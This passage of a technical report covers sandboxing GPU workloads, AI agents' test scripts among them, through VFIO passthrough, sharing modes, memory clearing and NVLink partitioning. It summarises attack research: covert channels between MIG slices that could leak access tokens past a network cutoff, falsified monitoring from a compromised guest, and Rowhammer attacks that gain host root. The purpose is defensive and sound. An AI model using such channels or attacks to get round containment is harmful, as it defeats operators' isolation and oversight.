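Inside the guest, a small program called NVRC starts first. It finds the GPU, loads NVIDIA's driver and creates the device files. It also runs a tool from NVIDIA's Container Toolkit to write a CDI specification for the GPU. The Kata agent then uses this specification to set up the job's container.

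The host also has a CDI specification, but it describes the VFIO device rather than NVIDIA's libraries. The toolkit's risky work therefore happens only in the guest.

Kata also keeps the guest's file system small. Its build process creates a complete Ubuntu system with NVIDIA's driver, then copies only the necessary files into the final image, so an attacker who breaks out of the container finds few tools in the guest.

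How a host can divide its GPUs between guests is less clear. NVIDIA says that all of a host's GPUs must go to one Kata virtual machine and that operators can't set up only some of them for Kata. Yet NVIDIA's example job requests a single GPU, and Kata's documentation also describes single-GPU jobs. The restriction may only mean that a host can't mix Kata with ordinary GPU containers.

Neither document describes the example job's arrangement, in which two teams have four GPUs each. On machines that connect GPUs through NVSwitch chips, this arrangement also requires partitions, which the section on fast links covers. For confidential guests, Kata now lists a mode that assigns all eight GPUs and four switches to one job, as well as the single-GPU mode.

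### Why eight-GPU guests start slowly

Landon Clipp, whose GPU container service runs on Kata and QEMU, found that virtual machines with eight GPUs took more than 30 minutes to boot. This wastes four GPU-hours, which is mainly an annoyance for a week-long training run but makes the sandbox useless for an AI agent testing a script for two minutes. According to KubeFM, newer kernels, cold-plugging and the newer IOMMUFD kernel interface together cut the delay to minutes.

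Part of the delay comes from the host having to find, clear and pin all of the guest's memory before the guest boots, because the GPU may access any of it by DMA. A guest with 1 TB of memory therefore takes up 1 TB of host memory from the start, even if the training script needs only a quarter of it.

Gunthorpe and Tian explain in *IOMMUFD* that IOMMUFD is meant to replace VFIO's own code for managing the IOMMU's tables. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it pins each piece of memory only once, even when several sets of tables refer to it. This may help most when a guest has many GPUs. Not all software can use IOMMUFD yet. KubeVirt, a tool for running virtual machines on Kubernetes, still needed the older interface in July 2026.

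The GPU's address windows can cause an even longer delay. The largest window of a B200, one of NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs, covers 256 GB, so eight B200s need about 2 TB of addresses. These addresses don't use up main memory, but the guest needs room for them. QEMU sometimes reserves too little, and the guest then can't use the GPU. *GPU Virtualization with VFIO, NVIDIA AI Enterprise, and AMD SR-IOV* (Trifonov and Strumecki, 2026) describes how the cloud company CloudRift avoids this by adding up the GPUs' reported window sizes and setting the amount of space itself.

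While a guest boots, its kernel turns the device's memory access off and on to measure the size of each window. With passthrough, each change can make the host remap an enormous window. A patch to the guest's kernel turned access off and on once per device instead of once per window. Augustin, in *VM boots slowly with large-BAR GPU Passthrough due to pci/probe.c redundancy*, tested the patch on a DGX H100, an eight-GPU NVIDIA server, where it cut the measured start-up time from 2 minutes 30 seconds to 1 minute 30 seconds.

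The delays were much longer on B200 machines at Ubicloud, an open-source cloud company. *Virtualizing NVIDIA HGX B200 GPUs with Open Source* (Yucesoy and Satzger, 2025) reports that guests with four or eight GPUs stalled for several minutes and, in extreme cases, for over an hour. Yucesoy and Satzger traced the problem to old versions of QEMU, including the one in Ubuntu 24.04, which mapped the windows very slowly. QEMU 10.1 brought boot times back to normal.

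Operators who can't upgrade can tell QEMU not to map the windows. The guest then boots quickly, but every access to a window goes through slower code in QEMU. Yucesoy and Satzger say most AI jobs lose little or no speed, though they publish no benchmark figures.

Ubicloud also had to replace Cloud Hypervisor, its usual monitor, with QEMU for the B200. Under Cloud Hypervisor, the driver loaded and NVIDIA's status tool, nvidia-smi, showed a healthy GPU, but CUDA would not start. CUDA required the B200 to be behind a PCI port, as it is on a physical machine, but Cloud Hypervisor could only attach it directly to the top of the virtual PCI bus. QEMU could add the port, but it has much more code and so a larger attack surface.

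### Running a host without NVIDIA's driver

Most GPU management tools communicate with NVIDIA's driver on the host, so they stop working once VFIO controls the GPU. Clipp found that almost every tool depended on this driver, including the software that reports a host's GPUs to Kubernetes. Clipp's service instead finds GPUs by scanning the host's PCI devices. CLASTIX's *GPU-Based CaaS, Platform Engineering, and the Future of Multi-Tenancy* (2025) also lists GPU "leases" as part of Clipp's design, meant to make it safe to reuse a GPU for another customer.

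Giving a virtual machine a whole GPU also weakens monitoring. NVIDIA's GPU Operator installs its monitoring tools on hosts for ordinary containers but not on Kata hosts. An administrator can run the tools inside the guest, where the driver is, and still detect an overheating GPU or a stalled job. The tools are less useful against an attacker, who can falsify their reports after taking over the guest's kernel.

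The driver can also interfere when an operator switches a GPU from containers to virtual machines. Linux can't detach a GPU while any host program has its device file open, and monitoring tools often keep it open continuously. CloudRift stops these tools, turns off the setting that keeps the driver active, unloads four parts of the driver and only then binds the GPU to VFIO. An nvidia-smi process left running can block this procedure. Cozystack's *GPU Passthrough Fails on a Host with a Pre-installed NVIDIA Driver* describes a case in which NVIDIA's Operator left a manually installed driver in place, and the set-up never finished.

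For these reasons, operators usually reserve some hosts for passthrough and others for ordinary containers. NVIDIA's Operator requires this separation. The newer Kubernetes plugin can switch individual GPUs between the two uses as jobs request them, but this feature was still in alpha in July 2026. If a container and a virtual machine request the same GPU at nearly the same time, Kubernetes can allocate it to both, and whichever starts second fails. The plugin's documentation suggests separate hosts as one way to avoid this.

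CloudRift says a host can use some GPUs itself and pass others to guests, provided it has the open-source version of NVIDIA's driver. NVIDIA's support staff told CloudRift in February 2026 that NVIDIA AI Enterprise, the paid software package, does not support this.

Separate hosts are simpler to secure, because no job on a passthrough host needs NVIDIA's driver in the host's kernel. But they waste GPUs whenever demand shifts, since ordinary jobs can't use idle GPUs on a passthrough host until the operator converts the host.

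Returning a GPU to the host can fail too. CloudRift runs a short CUDA test after each return, because a GPU may appear in nvidia-smi and still not work in a container. Some of its RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 cards stopped responding after use in virtual machines. CloudRift reported that they recovered only after a restart of the host, which would also end every other job on it. CloudRift's H100 and B200 GPUs did not have this problem.

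Operators can't move a running guest with a physical GPU to another host or resume it from a snapshot. Installing a new host kernel therefore means stopping the job and restarting it from its last checkpoint. This makes it tempting to postpone security updates on hosts with long training runs.

### Fly.io's GPU machines

Fly.io is a public cloud company that runs each customer's container in its own virtual machine, normally with Firecracker. Because Firecracker can't pass GPUs through, Fly.io used Cloud Hypervisor for its GPU service. In February 2025, the company explained in *We Were Wrong About GPUs* why it was scaling back its plans for the service.

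GPUs had "terrified" Fly.io's security team, which considered them close to the worst possible device to give a customer. They move large amounts of data by DMA in several directions, often directly to other GPUs, and run whatever computation the customer chooses. All of this happens outside the virtual machine boundary the company normally relied on.

Fly.io put its GPUs on separate servers, so a successful attack through a GPU would not reach customers who had no GPU. This was expensive, because only jobs that needed a GPU could run on those servers and the rest of their capacity often went unused. The company also paid two security firms, Atredis and Tetrel, for large assessments of the design.

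NVIDIA recommended either an ordinary Kubernetes cluster in which all GPU customers shared a kernel, or a conventional virtual machine monitor such as VMware. Either would have been quicker to build. Fly.io thought it could have made QEMU secure enough, but it wanted its machines to start in milliseconds. It spent months trying to get Cloud Hypervisor to work with NVIDIA's software for dividing a GPU between virtual machines, and at one point edited the driver's binary code so that the driver would treat Cloud Hypervisor as QEMU. This failed, so customers could rent only whole GPUs.

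Fly.io's director of security later described the work in a talk, *Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io* (Braun, 2025). According to a summary by conference-intel, the team studied attacks from one PCI device on another, the ACS settings that affect them, and changes to GPU firmware that remain after a customer leaves. The team also found that data-centre staff had installed NVLink cables between GPUs without authorization. These cables connect GPUs directly and bypass the IOMMU, so checking that the software was configured correctly would not have revealed the problem.

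Fly.io did not report a successful attack, and it blamed weak demand, not security, for its GPU service's disappointing results. Most developers wanted to send requests to a language model, not manage a GPU. AI developers who train their own models do need GPUs, so Fly.io's commercial reasons don't apply to them, but its technical reasons do. An AI developer with a large cluster can also keep dedicated GPU servers busy more easily than Fly.io could.

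### Docker's experimental option

The experimental GPU option in Docker Sandboxes also relies on VFIO. Users have to turn on two settings before its command appears. The option needs a GPU that nothing else is using, so a desktop user would normally need a second GPU for the sandbox.

Users also have to supply the driver. Docker publishes the driver's kernel modules for its guest kernel and provides a script that downloads NVIDIA's matching libraries and firmware, then packs everything into one file. Each Docker Sandboxes release uses a specific guest kernel, so users must rebuild this file after every upgrade, or GPU jobs may fail.

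The user can attach a GPU only when creating the sandbox, as in Kata's reference set-up. Requesting a GPU when reconnecting to an existing sandbox has no effect. An agent that writes code for an hour before testing it on the GPU must therefore hold the GPU for the whole hour or run the test in a new sandbox.

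## Sharing a GPU and handing it to the next job

Suppose two AI agents are each testing a short script that needs about a tenth of a GPU. The operator gives each script its own gVisor sandbox but puts both on one GPU, so that less of it sits idle. The sandboxes limit what each script can do to the host's kernel, but they have little effect inside the GPU, where both scripts use the same memory chips and processors. A similar problem arises if the scripts run one after the other, because the second gets a GPU that the first has just used.

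Large training jobs usually fill whole GPUs, so sharing matters mostly for small tests, interactive work and models that receive few requests. NVIDIA offers four ways to share a GPU, and they separate jobs to very different degrees.

### Time-slicing and the Multi-Process Service

With time-slicing, jobs take short turns using the whole GPU. An administrator can make Kubernetes count each physical GPU as several "replicas" and assign them to different jobs. According to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, a job with two replicas does not get twice the computing time, because the GPU divides its time equally between processes. A job can therefore get more time by starting more processes.

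NVIDIA warns that replicas have no memory or fault isolation, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* gives a similar warning to users of Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. One job still can't read another's data just by guessing an address, because each process has its own GPU page tables, which translate its addresses into locations in GPU memory. But no job has a reserved share of that memory, so one job can fill it and make another fail. A serious error in one job can also crash another.

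Time-slicing also makes it harder to find out which job is misbehaving. When NVIDIA's Kubernetes plugin handles the time-slicing, NVIDIA's usual tool for exporting GPU measurements can't match the measurements to containers.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes run on a GPU at once, which is more efficient when each process alone would leave most of the GPU idle. Each process has a separate GPU address space, and administrators can cap its share of computing power and memory. Kubernetes SIGs' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service* recommends MPS for cooperating workloads.

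MPS is a poor fit for two agents' untrusted scripts because they are not cooperating workloads and MPS handles failures badly. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that a fault in one process can end every process sharing the GPU, and they designed a modified MPS to contain the most common memory faults. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* warns that abruptly stopping one process can also leave the others hanging or corrupt their work, so an operator who kills a suspicious job could damage someone else's.

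MPS normally serves one Linux user at a time. Administrators can lift this restriction, but NVIDIA tells them to do so only if they can safely disregard isolation between users.

The reasoning behind Google Cloud's warning against letting sandboxed jobs take turns on one GPU applies at least as strongly to MPS.

### Multi-Instance GPU

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one GPU into as many as seven hardware slices. It is available mainly on data-centre GPUs, starting with the A100. Each slice has its own cache banks, memory controllers and paths between them (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022, *Spy in the GPU-box*). A job in one slice can't fill another slice's memory or use up its memory bandwidth. *GPU Concurrency* (Searles, 2021) lists error isolation as another advantage over MPS. The main inconvenience is that administrators can change the slices only while the GPU is idle.

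MIG slices are not fully separated, because they all share the last level of the TLB, the GPU's cache of recent address translations. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024), which has co-authors from NVIDIA, found that jobs in different slices slow each other down by competing for this shared level.

Containers that use different MIG slices of a GPU still share one NVIDIA driver in the host's kernel, with or without gVisor, so a job that takes over the host through that driver can reach every slice.

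### Virtual GPUs

NVIDIA's vGPU software lets several virtual machines share a GPU. Each guest runs its own NVIDIA driver, and a manager on the host divides up the hardware. The guests either take turns using the GPU or, on GPUs with MIG, each get a slice. Kata can use vGPUs as well as whole GPUs, according to Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata*.

How the host presents a vGPU depends on the GPU's generation. Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines* explains that for generations up to the A100 and A30, the host driver creates "mediated devices", software objects that a virtual machine monitor can attach to a guest. KVM Forum's *Upstreaming NVIDIA vGPU Support* (2025) proposed adding a newer design to the standard Linux kernel. This design represents each vGPU as a PCI virtual function, a part of the card that looks like a separate device, so the IOMMU can tell its memory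 requests from those of other guests.

With vGPU, as with whole-GPU passthrough, a job that exploits the driver in its guest gains control of that guest. But vGPU also requires NVIDIA software on the host, which passthrough does not, and this software, the vGPU manager, is the attacker's next target. NVIDIA's security bulletin of September 2026 listed flaws in its vGPU software.

| | Time-slicing | MPS | MIG | vGPU |
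|---|---|---|---|---|
| How jobs run | In turns | At the same time | At the same time, in hardware slices | In turns or in MIG slices |
| GPU memory | Separate addresses, no reserved share | Separate addresses, optional limits | Separate memory for each slice | A fixed share for each guest |
| Caches and bandwidth | Shared | Shared | Separate, except the last-level TLB | Mostly separate only with MIG slices |
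| Effect of a serious fault | Can spread to other jobs | Can end every job on the GPU | Normally stays in the slice | Normally stays in the slice, if the guest has one |
| NVIDIA's kernel driver | One for all containers | One for all containers | One for all containers | One in each guest, plus the manager on the host |

For untrusted jobs that must share a GPU, vGPUs backed by MIG slices offer the strongest separation of the four options, because they divide both the hardware and the driver that jobs reach first. However, NVIDIA does not support vGPU on Arm-based machines, including its Grace Hopper systems.

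### Forwarding GPU commands from a guest

A guest can also use a GPU that stays entirely under the host's control. With command forwarding, software in the guest sends GPU requests to a program on the host, which passes them to the host's driver and returns the results.

From about 2009, research systems such as vCUDA and rCUDA let many guests share a GPU without special hardware by replacing the CUDA library in the guest. When a program called a CUDA function, the replacement library sent the call to a host process, which made the same call to the real library. But developers using this approach have to imitate a large library that changes with every release, and sending large amounts of data with the calls can be slow.

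An experimental project called virtio-nvgpu forwards requests at a lower level. Linuxiac's *virtio-nvgpu Brings Shared NVIDIA GPU Access to Linux KVM Guests* (2026) reports that the guest keeps NVIDIA's own libraries and that a small kernel driver in the guest forwards their requests to the NVIDIA driver on the host. It resembles nvproxy, with a virtual machine in place of gVisor's sentry, and also has to keep up with changes in NVIDIA's private interface.

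Nestri Labs is developing virtio-nvgpu for streaming games, and has shown four guests using one GeForce RTX 3060 at the same time. The company measured overhead of about 2% or less for typical graphics work. The project's CUDA support does little more than detect the GPU, so virtio-nvgpu is not ready to run the agents' test scripts.

Command forwarding exposes host code that whole-GPU passthrough does not. A hostile guest can attack the program that receives its requests, and any requests that program passes on reach NVIDIA's driver in the host's kernel. A flaw in that driver could give the job control of the host, as it could under gVisor. Systems that forward CUDA calls also expose the CUDA library in the host process. Linuxiac notes that virtio-nvgpu isolates guests less well than passthrough.

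### Data left in GPU memory

A job can leak data to the next one by leaving it in GPU memory. Besides its main memory, a GPU has small, fast areas of local memory on the chip, which groups of threads use. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that some GPUs did not clear these areas before another user's program ran, so that program could read the data left there. The researchers recovered enough data to reconstruct another user's conversation with a language model.

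The affected GPUs came from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. The researchers did not find the flaw on NVIDIA's GPUs, although earlier studies had found leftover data in several types of NVIDIA GPU memory, in some cases across virtual machines. A sandbox does not help with this kind of leak, because GPU programs normally read local memory and do so without a system call.

### Side channels between jobs

Two jobs can affect each other's speed even when neither can read the other's memory. If a neighbour's work slows a job down, timing the job can reveal something about that work, which is called a side channel. If both jobs cooperate, one can send a message by deliberately slowing the other, which is called a covert channel. The TLB that MIG slices share allows this, according to the survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024).

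In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found two more channels between MIG slices on NVIDIA's GH200, a data-centre module that combines an Arm processor with a Hopper GPU. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each region of main memory, and the driver moves heavily used regions into GPU memory. All slices share one limited pool of counters, so a job can detect when its neighbour is using them. The slices also share the driver, which moves memory more slowly when another job keeps it busy.

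The counters carried about 8,500 bits per second between two slices, with a 1.5% error rate. The delays in the driver carried about 8,100 bits per second, with a 4% error rate. At the higher speed, copying a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights would take about five months, and sending a 1,000-character access token would take about a second.

A covert channel needs a cooperating sender, such as a poisoned package in a job without network access. The package could pass the job's token to a colluding program that has network access in another slice of the GPU. An operator who relies on cutting off the network to contain a job should therefore give that job a whole GPU.

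Without a cooperating sender, an attacker learns much less. Nazaraliyev and colleagues told ten GPU programs apart with 94% accuracy and identified which language model a neighbour was running with roughly 90% accuracy. Their estimates of how many tokens (word pieces) the model processed were off by 4.6 on average. They did not recover the text or the model's weights.

NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink connections. The researchers replied that the attack does not require a shared NVLink connection. The argument that the leak is coarse is reasonable for side channels between teams in one company, who may already know which models their colleagues run. It is weaker for the covert channel, which is fast enough to carry secrets.

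### Bit flips in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Reading one row rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and change their bits. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. Because the effect is physical, a job can cause it with memory accesses that every software check permits.

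*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first demonstration of a Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU's memory. The researchers tested an RTX A6000 workstation card for 30 hours per memory bank and found eight bit flips in four banks. A single flipped bit could cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% (The Hacker News, 2025).

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used bit flips to take over the GPU and then the host. An ordinary job changed an entry in its own page tables, which are stored in the GPU's memory, and gained access to all of that memory, including other jobs' data. In 1,000 trials, the attack recovered another program's private encryption key 44 times. It could also copy a language model's weights or change the GPU's code so that several image models gave almost entirely wrong answers.

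The job then became root on the host, even though the IOMMU was on. The IOMMU blocked the GPU from most of the host's memory, but it had to allow access to the buffers that the GPU uses to send messages to NVIDIA's driver. The driver used values from those buffers without checking them, so an attacker who controlled the GPU could make the driver overwrite other kernel memory. The researchers also assumed that an attacker could locate certain kernel data.

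GPUBreach works with time-slicing and MPS. The researchers do not know whether it works with MIG. The attack does not apply to time-sliced vGPUs because they lack the unified memory it needs.

### Whether error correction or an IOMMU stops the attacks

GPUBreach required the card's error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. ECC stores extra bits with each small block of data, which let the GPU correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two, but three can go unnoticed. On cards like the A6000, ECC reduces speed by up to 10% and memory by about 6%. The researchers found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default.

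*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then defeated ECC. It tested four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, and produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte with ECC off, compared with about 16 for GPUHammer. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fell in the same block.

On an A6000 with ECC on, the researchers gained root on the host in two ways. The first used an error that ECC missed, and it worked with the IOMMU on. The second used errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and it worked only with the IOMMU off. The GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop the program after such an error, which was long enough for the attack. The table also includes GDDRHammer and GeForge, two attacks that other researchers published in 2026.

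| Attack | ECC | IOMMU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer and GeForge | Off | Off | Root on the host |
| GPUBreach | Off | On | Root on the host |
| GPUThor, with an error that ECC missed | On | On | Root on the host |
| GPUThor, with errors that ECC detected | On | Off | Root on the host |

The two protections are therefore not sufficient even together, but they make the attack much harder. On the A6000 with ECC on, the researchers found 94 errors that ECC detected and only one that it missed. Finding usable errors took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. An agent's test script runs for far less than four days, but many training jobs run longer.

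In advice updated in August 2026, NVIDIA recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring memory errors and reviewing how jobs share GPUs (OSG, 2026). It also says that a correctly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the attack on the host. "Limit" is more accurate, because one of the two GPUThor attacks succeeded with the IOMMU on.

Whole-GPU passthrough should confine attacks like these to the guest, because the driver that trusts the GPU's messages runs in the guest and the IOMMU restricts the GPU to the guest's memory. gVisor would probably not stop them, because the damage comes from memory accesses inside the GPU, which nvproxy does not inspect, and the driver runs in the host's kernel.

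An attacker can also flip bits just to cause disruption. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour of attack. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until a reset, and recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. The A100 and later data-centre GPUs can usually limit such an error to the program that caused it.

### Which GPUs are affected

All the bit flips in these studies occurred on workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. GPUHammer found none on an A100, a data-centre GPU that uses HBM memory instead. GPUThor found none on the A10, A30, L4 or L40 data-centre GPUs, or on several newer workstation and consumer cards.

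These results are encouraging for AI developers, whose large training hosts mostly use GPUs with HBM, but they do not prove that those GPUs are safe. GPUThor did not test the H100 or B200. The Hacker News reported that the H100 is unaffected because its memory chips have built-in error correction, but researchers have defeated similar protection in ordinary computer memory. NVIDIA's notice lists Hopper and Blackwell, the generations that include the H100 and B200, among those that Rowhammer may affect.

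Side channels are a more immediate concern than bit flips on data-centre hardware, because researchers demonstrated them on the GH200 itself. An operator who runs agents' small tests on workstation cards to save money has more reason to worry about bit flips, because those are the cards on which they have been proven. Many of those cards also do not support MIG.

### Preparing a GPU for the next job

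Giving each job a whole GPU removes the risks of simultaneous sharing, but between jobs the operator still has to deal with leftover data, programs that are still running, and changes to the hardware or firmware.

Clearing memory deals with leftover data. GPUBreach reports that, on the A6000, NVIDIA's software fills GPU memory with zeros after a program frees it. This protects successive containers reasonably well, because the host's driver controls the GPU throughout. The observation covers only one card, so operators should test their own.

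With passthrough, the driver that normally clears the GPU's memory runs in the guest. If the guest crashes or the operator shuts it down abruptly, the driver may never clear the memory. The next guest's driver might clear it before programs can use it, but an attacker who controls that guest's kernel can bypass the driver and read the memory directly. The operator therefore needs to clear the GPU with trusted software between guests. Writing zeros to the main memory may still miss the small memories on the chip, like those LeftoverLocals exposed.

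A reset stops anything still running on the GPU and restores most of its settings. It may not clear the memory, because memory chips can keep their contents while the GPU's processors restart. It also leaves the firmware stored on the card unchanged.

A reset also cannot repair damaged memory. After an uncorrectable error, the GPU replaces the faulty row with a spare at the next reset. Lin and colleagues found that on the A6000, a memory bank runs out of spares after eight such errors. The ninth makes the GPU report a failure, and later faults in that bank persist through resets and reboots. A hostile job could leave a card in this state for the next user, so operators should check the card's error records after each job and withdraw any card that reports the failure. They should not rely only on the count of corrected errors, which becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

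An operator can check the firmware by comparing its version and measurements with NVIDIA's published values. On Hopper and later GPUs, the signed attestation report is better evidence than a version number, which malicious firmware could falsify. A match does not rule out flaws in NVIDIA's own firmware. In March 2025, ADGM relayed a warning about a firmware flaw in NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper boards that let a customer with ordinary GPU access cause a denial of service. The flaw affected versions before 1.6.0.

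A mismatch does not prove tampering either. Some Hopper GPUs failed attestation with certain driver versions because NVIDIA had permanently switched off a faulty part of their memory, which changed the measurements. NVIDIA said these failures were not a security vulnerability. An operator who sees a mismatch should still take the GPU out of service until someone finds the cause.

An operator who runs thousands of two-minute agent tests a day doesn't have time to do all of these checks after each one. A practical compromise is to reserve a group of GPUs for each team or trust level, clear the memory after every job, and do the reset and firmware checks when a GPU moves to another group.

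## Fast links between GPUs and between machines

The GPUs in a large training job have to exchange results after every step. The fastest ways to do this bypass the operating system, and some also bypass the IOMMU, so they avoid the places where a sandbox usually checks what a job is doing.

### What one training step has to move

In the simplest kind of parallel training, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the examples. Each GPU computes gradients, numbers that show how each weight should change. Before the next step, the GPUs average their gradients so that all copies stay identical.

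Suppose eight GPUs train a model with 7 billion weights. At 2 bytes per gradient, each GPU has 14 GB of gradients to average. A common method arranges the GPUs in a ring and divides the gradients into eight pieces of 1.75 GB. In each of the first seven rounds, every GPU sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values. Each GPU then has the complete sum for one piece, and seven more rounds distribute the sums to the others. Each GPU therefore sends 14 pieces, or 24.5 GB.

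| Link | Rate in one direction | Time to send 24.5 GB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink on an H100, nominal | 450 GB/s | 0.05 s |
| NVLink through NVSwitch, measured | 188 GB/s | 0.13 s |
| NVLink directly between GPUs, measured | 125 GB/s | 0.2 s |
| PCIe 5.0 with 16 lanes, typical | 55 GB/s | 0.45 s |
| 100 Gb/s network card, nominal | 12.5 GB/s | 2 s |
| 100 Gb/s network card with RDMA, measured | 11.4 GB/s | 2.1 s |
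| PCIe between four GPUs, measured | 6.3 GB/s | 3.9 s |

NVLink is NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, and it is faster than PCIe, the current form of PCI. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the total NVLink bandwidth in both directions as 900 GB/s for the H100 and twice that for the B200.

The measured NVLink and PCIe rates come from four-GPU tests in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025). Those GPUs had six or eight NVLink connections each, compared with 18 on an H100. *MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the network rate.

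If the arithmetic in a step takes one second, averaging gradients over an H100's NVLink adds about 0.05 seconds, while averaging them over a single 100 Gb/s network card adds two seconds. Training software reduces this delay by sending finished gradients while the GPU computes the rest, but the network card still adds at least one second.

The example job has four GPUs on each of two hosts. It can add up the gradients within each host first, so each host sends only 14 GB to the other. The transfer takes about 1.1 seconds over one 100 Gb/s network card. Large training hosts usually have several faster cards. Modal, a cloud company that runs customers' code in sandboxes, advertises a 3,200 Gb/s network for its GPU clusters, which could move 14 GB in about 0.04 seconds.

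Slower links can supplement NVLink but not replace it. *FlexLink* (2025) sent part of the traffic between GPUs in one server over PCIe and the network cards, which made one type of exchange up to 27% faster. But with eight GPUs and 14 rounds of communication, the extra delay in each round outweighed the gain.

### NVLink, NVSwitch and Fabric Manager

A program can use NVLink to copy data straight from one GPU's memory to another's, or to map the other GPU's memory and read it with ordinary instructions. In an eight-GPU host, switch chips called NVSwitches connect every GPU to every other at full speed. An H100 host has four of these chips and a B200 host has two.

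Because NVLink bypasses the IOMMU, the routing settings in the GPUs and switches determine which GPUs can communicate. A privileged NVIDIA program called Fabric Manager controls these settings. On B200 hosts, a second program, which NVIDIA adapted from its network switch software, handles part of this work.

With ordinary containers or gVisor, Fabric Manager normally joins all eight GPUs into one group, so separating jobs still depends on NVIDIA's driver on the host. Each guest virtual machine has its own driver, which an attacker may control. NVIDIA therefore says in the March 2025 version of its Fabric Manager guide that trusted software, not the guests, must control the switches that keep guests apart.

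A GPU divided with MIG cannot exchange data with other GPUs over NVLink, so a job that needs fast links needs whole GPUs.

### Three ways to divide an eight-GPU host

An operator can give all eight GPUs and the switches to one guest, which then runs Fabric Manager itself. A hostile job that takes over the guest's kernel can reprogram the switches, but no other job is using them. The host has to reset the GPUs and switches before the next guest starts.

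Alternatively, each guest can have one GPU with its NVLink connections turned off. This suits small tests, and the guests don't need to trust each other or share a switch. The host must block the links before it starts the guest.

In the third arrangement, Fabric Manager runs outside the guests and divides the GPUs into partitions. GPUs in the same partition communicate at full NVLink speed, and the switches block traffic to GPUs outside the partition. Guests receive GPUs but can't see the switches.

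| | One guest with eight GPUs | Guests with one GPU each | Partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs per guest | 8 | 1 | 1, 2, 4 or 8 |
| NVLink inside the guest | Full speed | Off | Full speed, if the guest has several GPUs |
| Control of the switches | The guest | Not needed | Fabric Manager, outside the guests |
| Main drawback | Small jobs waste GPUs | No fast link between GPUs | The host needs a trusted manager |

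On A100 hosts, NVIDIA also supports guests with four GPUs and three dedicated switches, but each GPU can use only six of its 12 NVLink connections. The host has to filter the guest's access to the switches' control registers, or the guest could turn disabled links back on. It also has to block the guest's other devices from reaching those registers, because a network card could bypass the filter by writing to them through DMA. For H100 and B200 hosts, NVIDIA lists only eight-GPU and one-GPU guests as configurations without an outside manager.

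NVIDIA recommends partitions because they support every guest size at full speed. Its design puts Fabric Manager in a small "service VM", a trusted virtual machine that controls the switches. OpenNebula, an open-source cloud platform, runs one on each host. Running Fabric Manager in a service VM is safer than running it directly on the host, because an attacker who exploits it would still be inside a virtual machine.

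Guests in a partition can still reach Fabric Manager on H100 and later systems, because their GPUs send it special packets over NVLink, partly to request changes to the switches for calculations that the switches perform. A hostile guest could try to exploit the code that handles these packets. NVIDIA recommends checking the switches' routing tables whenever a partition starts or ends, and provides a tool that reads them.

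### Ubicloud's B200 partitions

Ubicloud chose partitions for its B200 hosts because it wanted to rent out guests of several sizes. Yucesoy and Satzger describe how the company creates one:

1. The management system selects a free partition of the right size and asks Fabric Manager to activate it.
2. Fabric Manager sets the switches' routes so that the partition's GPUs can reach each other.
3. The management system assigns those GPUs to a virtual machine and starts it.
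4. When the virtual machine ends, the management system deactivates the partition.

NVIDIA defines 15 possible partitions for the host: one with all eight GPUs, two with four GPUs each, four with two each, and eight with one each. In the example, one team can have GPUs 1 to 4 and the other GPUs 5 to 8. But a three-GPU job has to take a four-GPU partition, and a two-GPU job can't use GPUs 2 and 3 even if both are free, because no two-GPU partition combines them.

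Fabric Manager numbers the GPUs differently from the host's PCI list. The management system has to translate between the two numberings, or it could give a guest a GPU whose links belong to another guest's partition.

Partitions can also make driver updates harder. Yucesoy and Satzger of Ubicloud report that the driver in each guest must match the Fabric Manager version exactly, and that even a small mismatch can stop CUDA from starting. NVIDIA, however, says messages between guests and Fabric Manager work across different driver versions on H100 and later systems. Ubicloud's experience is still a good reason to test a new driver in one partition before updating the rest.

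NVIDIA offers a similar arrangement for vGPUs, in which its software on the host controls the switches. Ubicloud rejected this option because it saw vGPUs as a product for small jobs that need part of a GPU, but NVIDIA says that guests with two or four GPUs also get full NVLink bandwidth this way.

### NVLink between machines

Some newer systems extend NVLink beyond one host. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of separate computers whose 72 GPUs can all communicate over NVLink. NVIDIA calls a set of computers connected this way an NVLink domain.

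A program can't use memory on another computer until sharing has been set up between the two machines. NVIDIA's Internode Memory Exchange service (IMEX) does this for GPU memory. One computer exports a piece of its GPU memory and another imports it, while the IMEX services on both coordinate over the ordinary network and work with the GPU drivers. According to NVIDIA, IMEX doesn't communicate directly with CUDA or with users' programs. Once sharing is set up, the data travels over NVLink.

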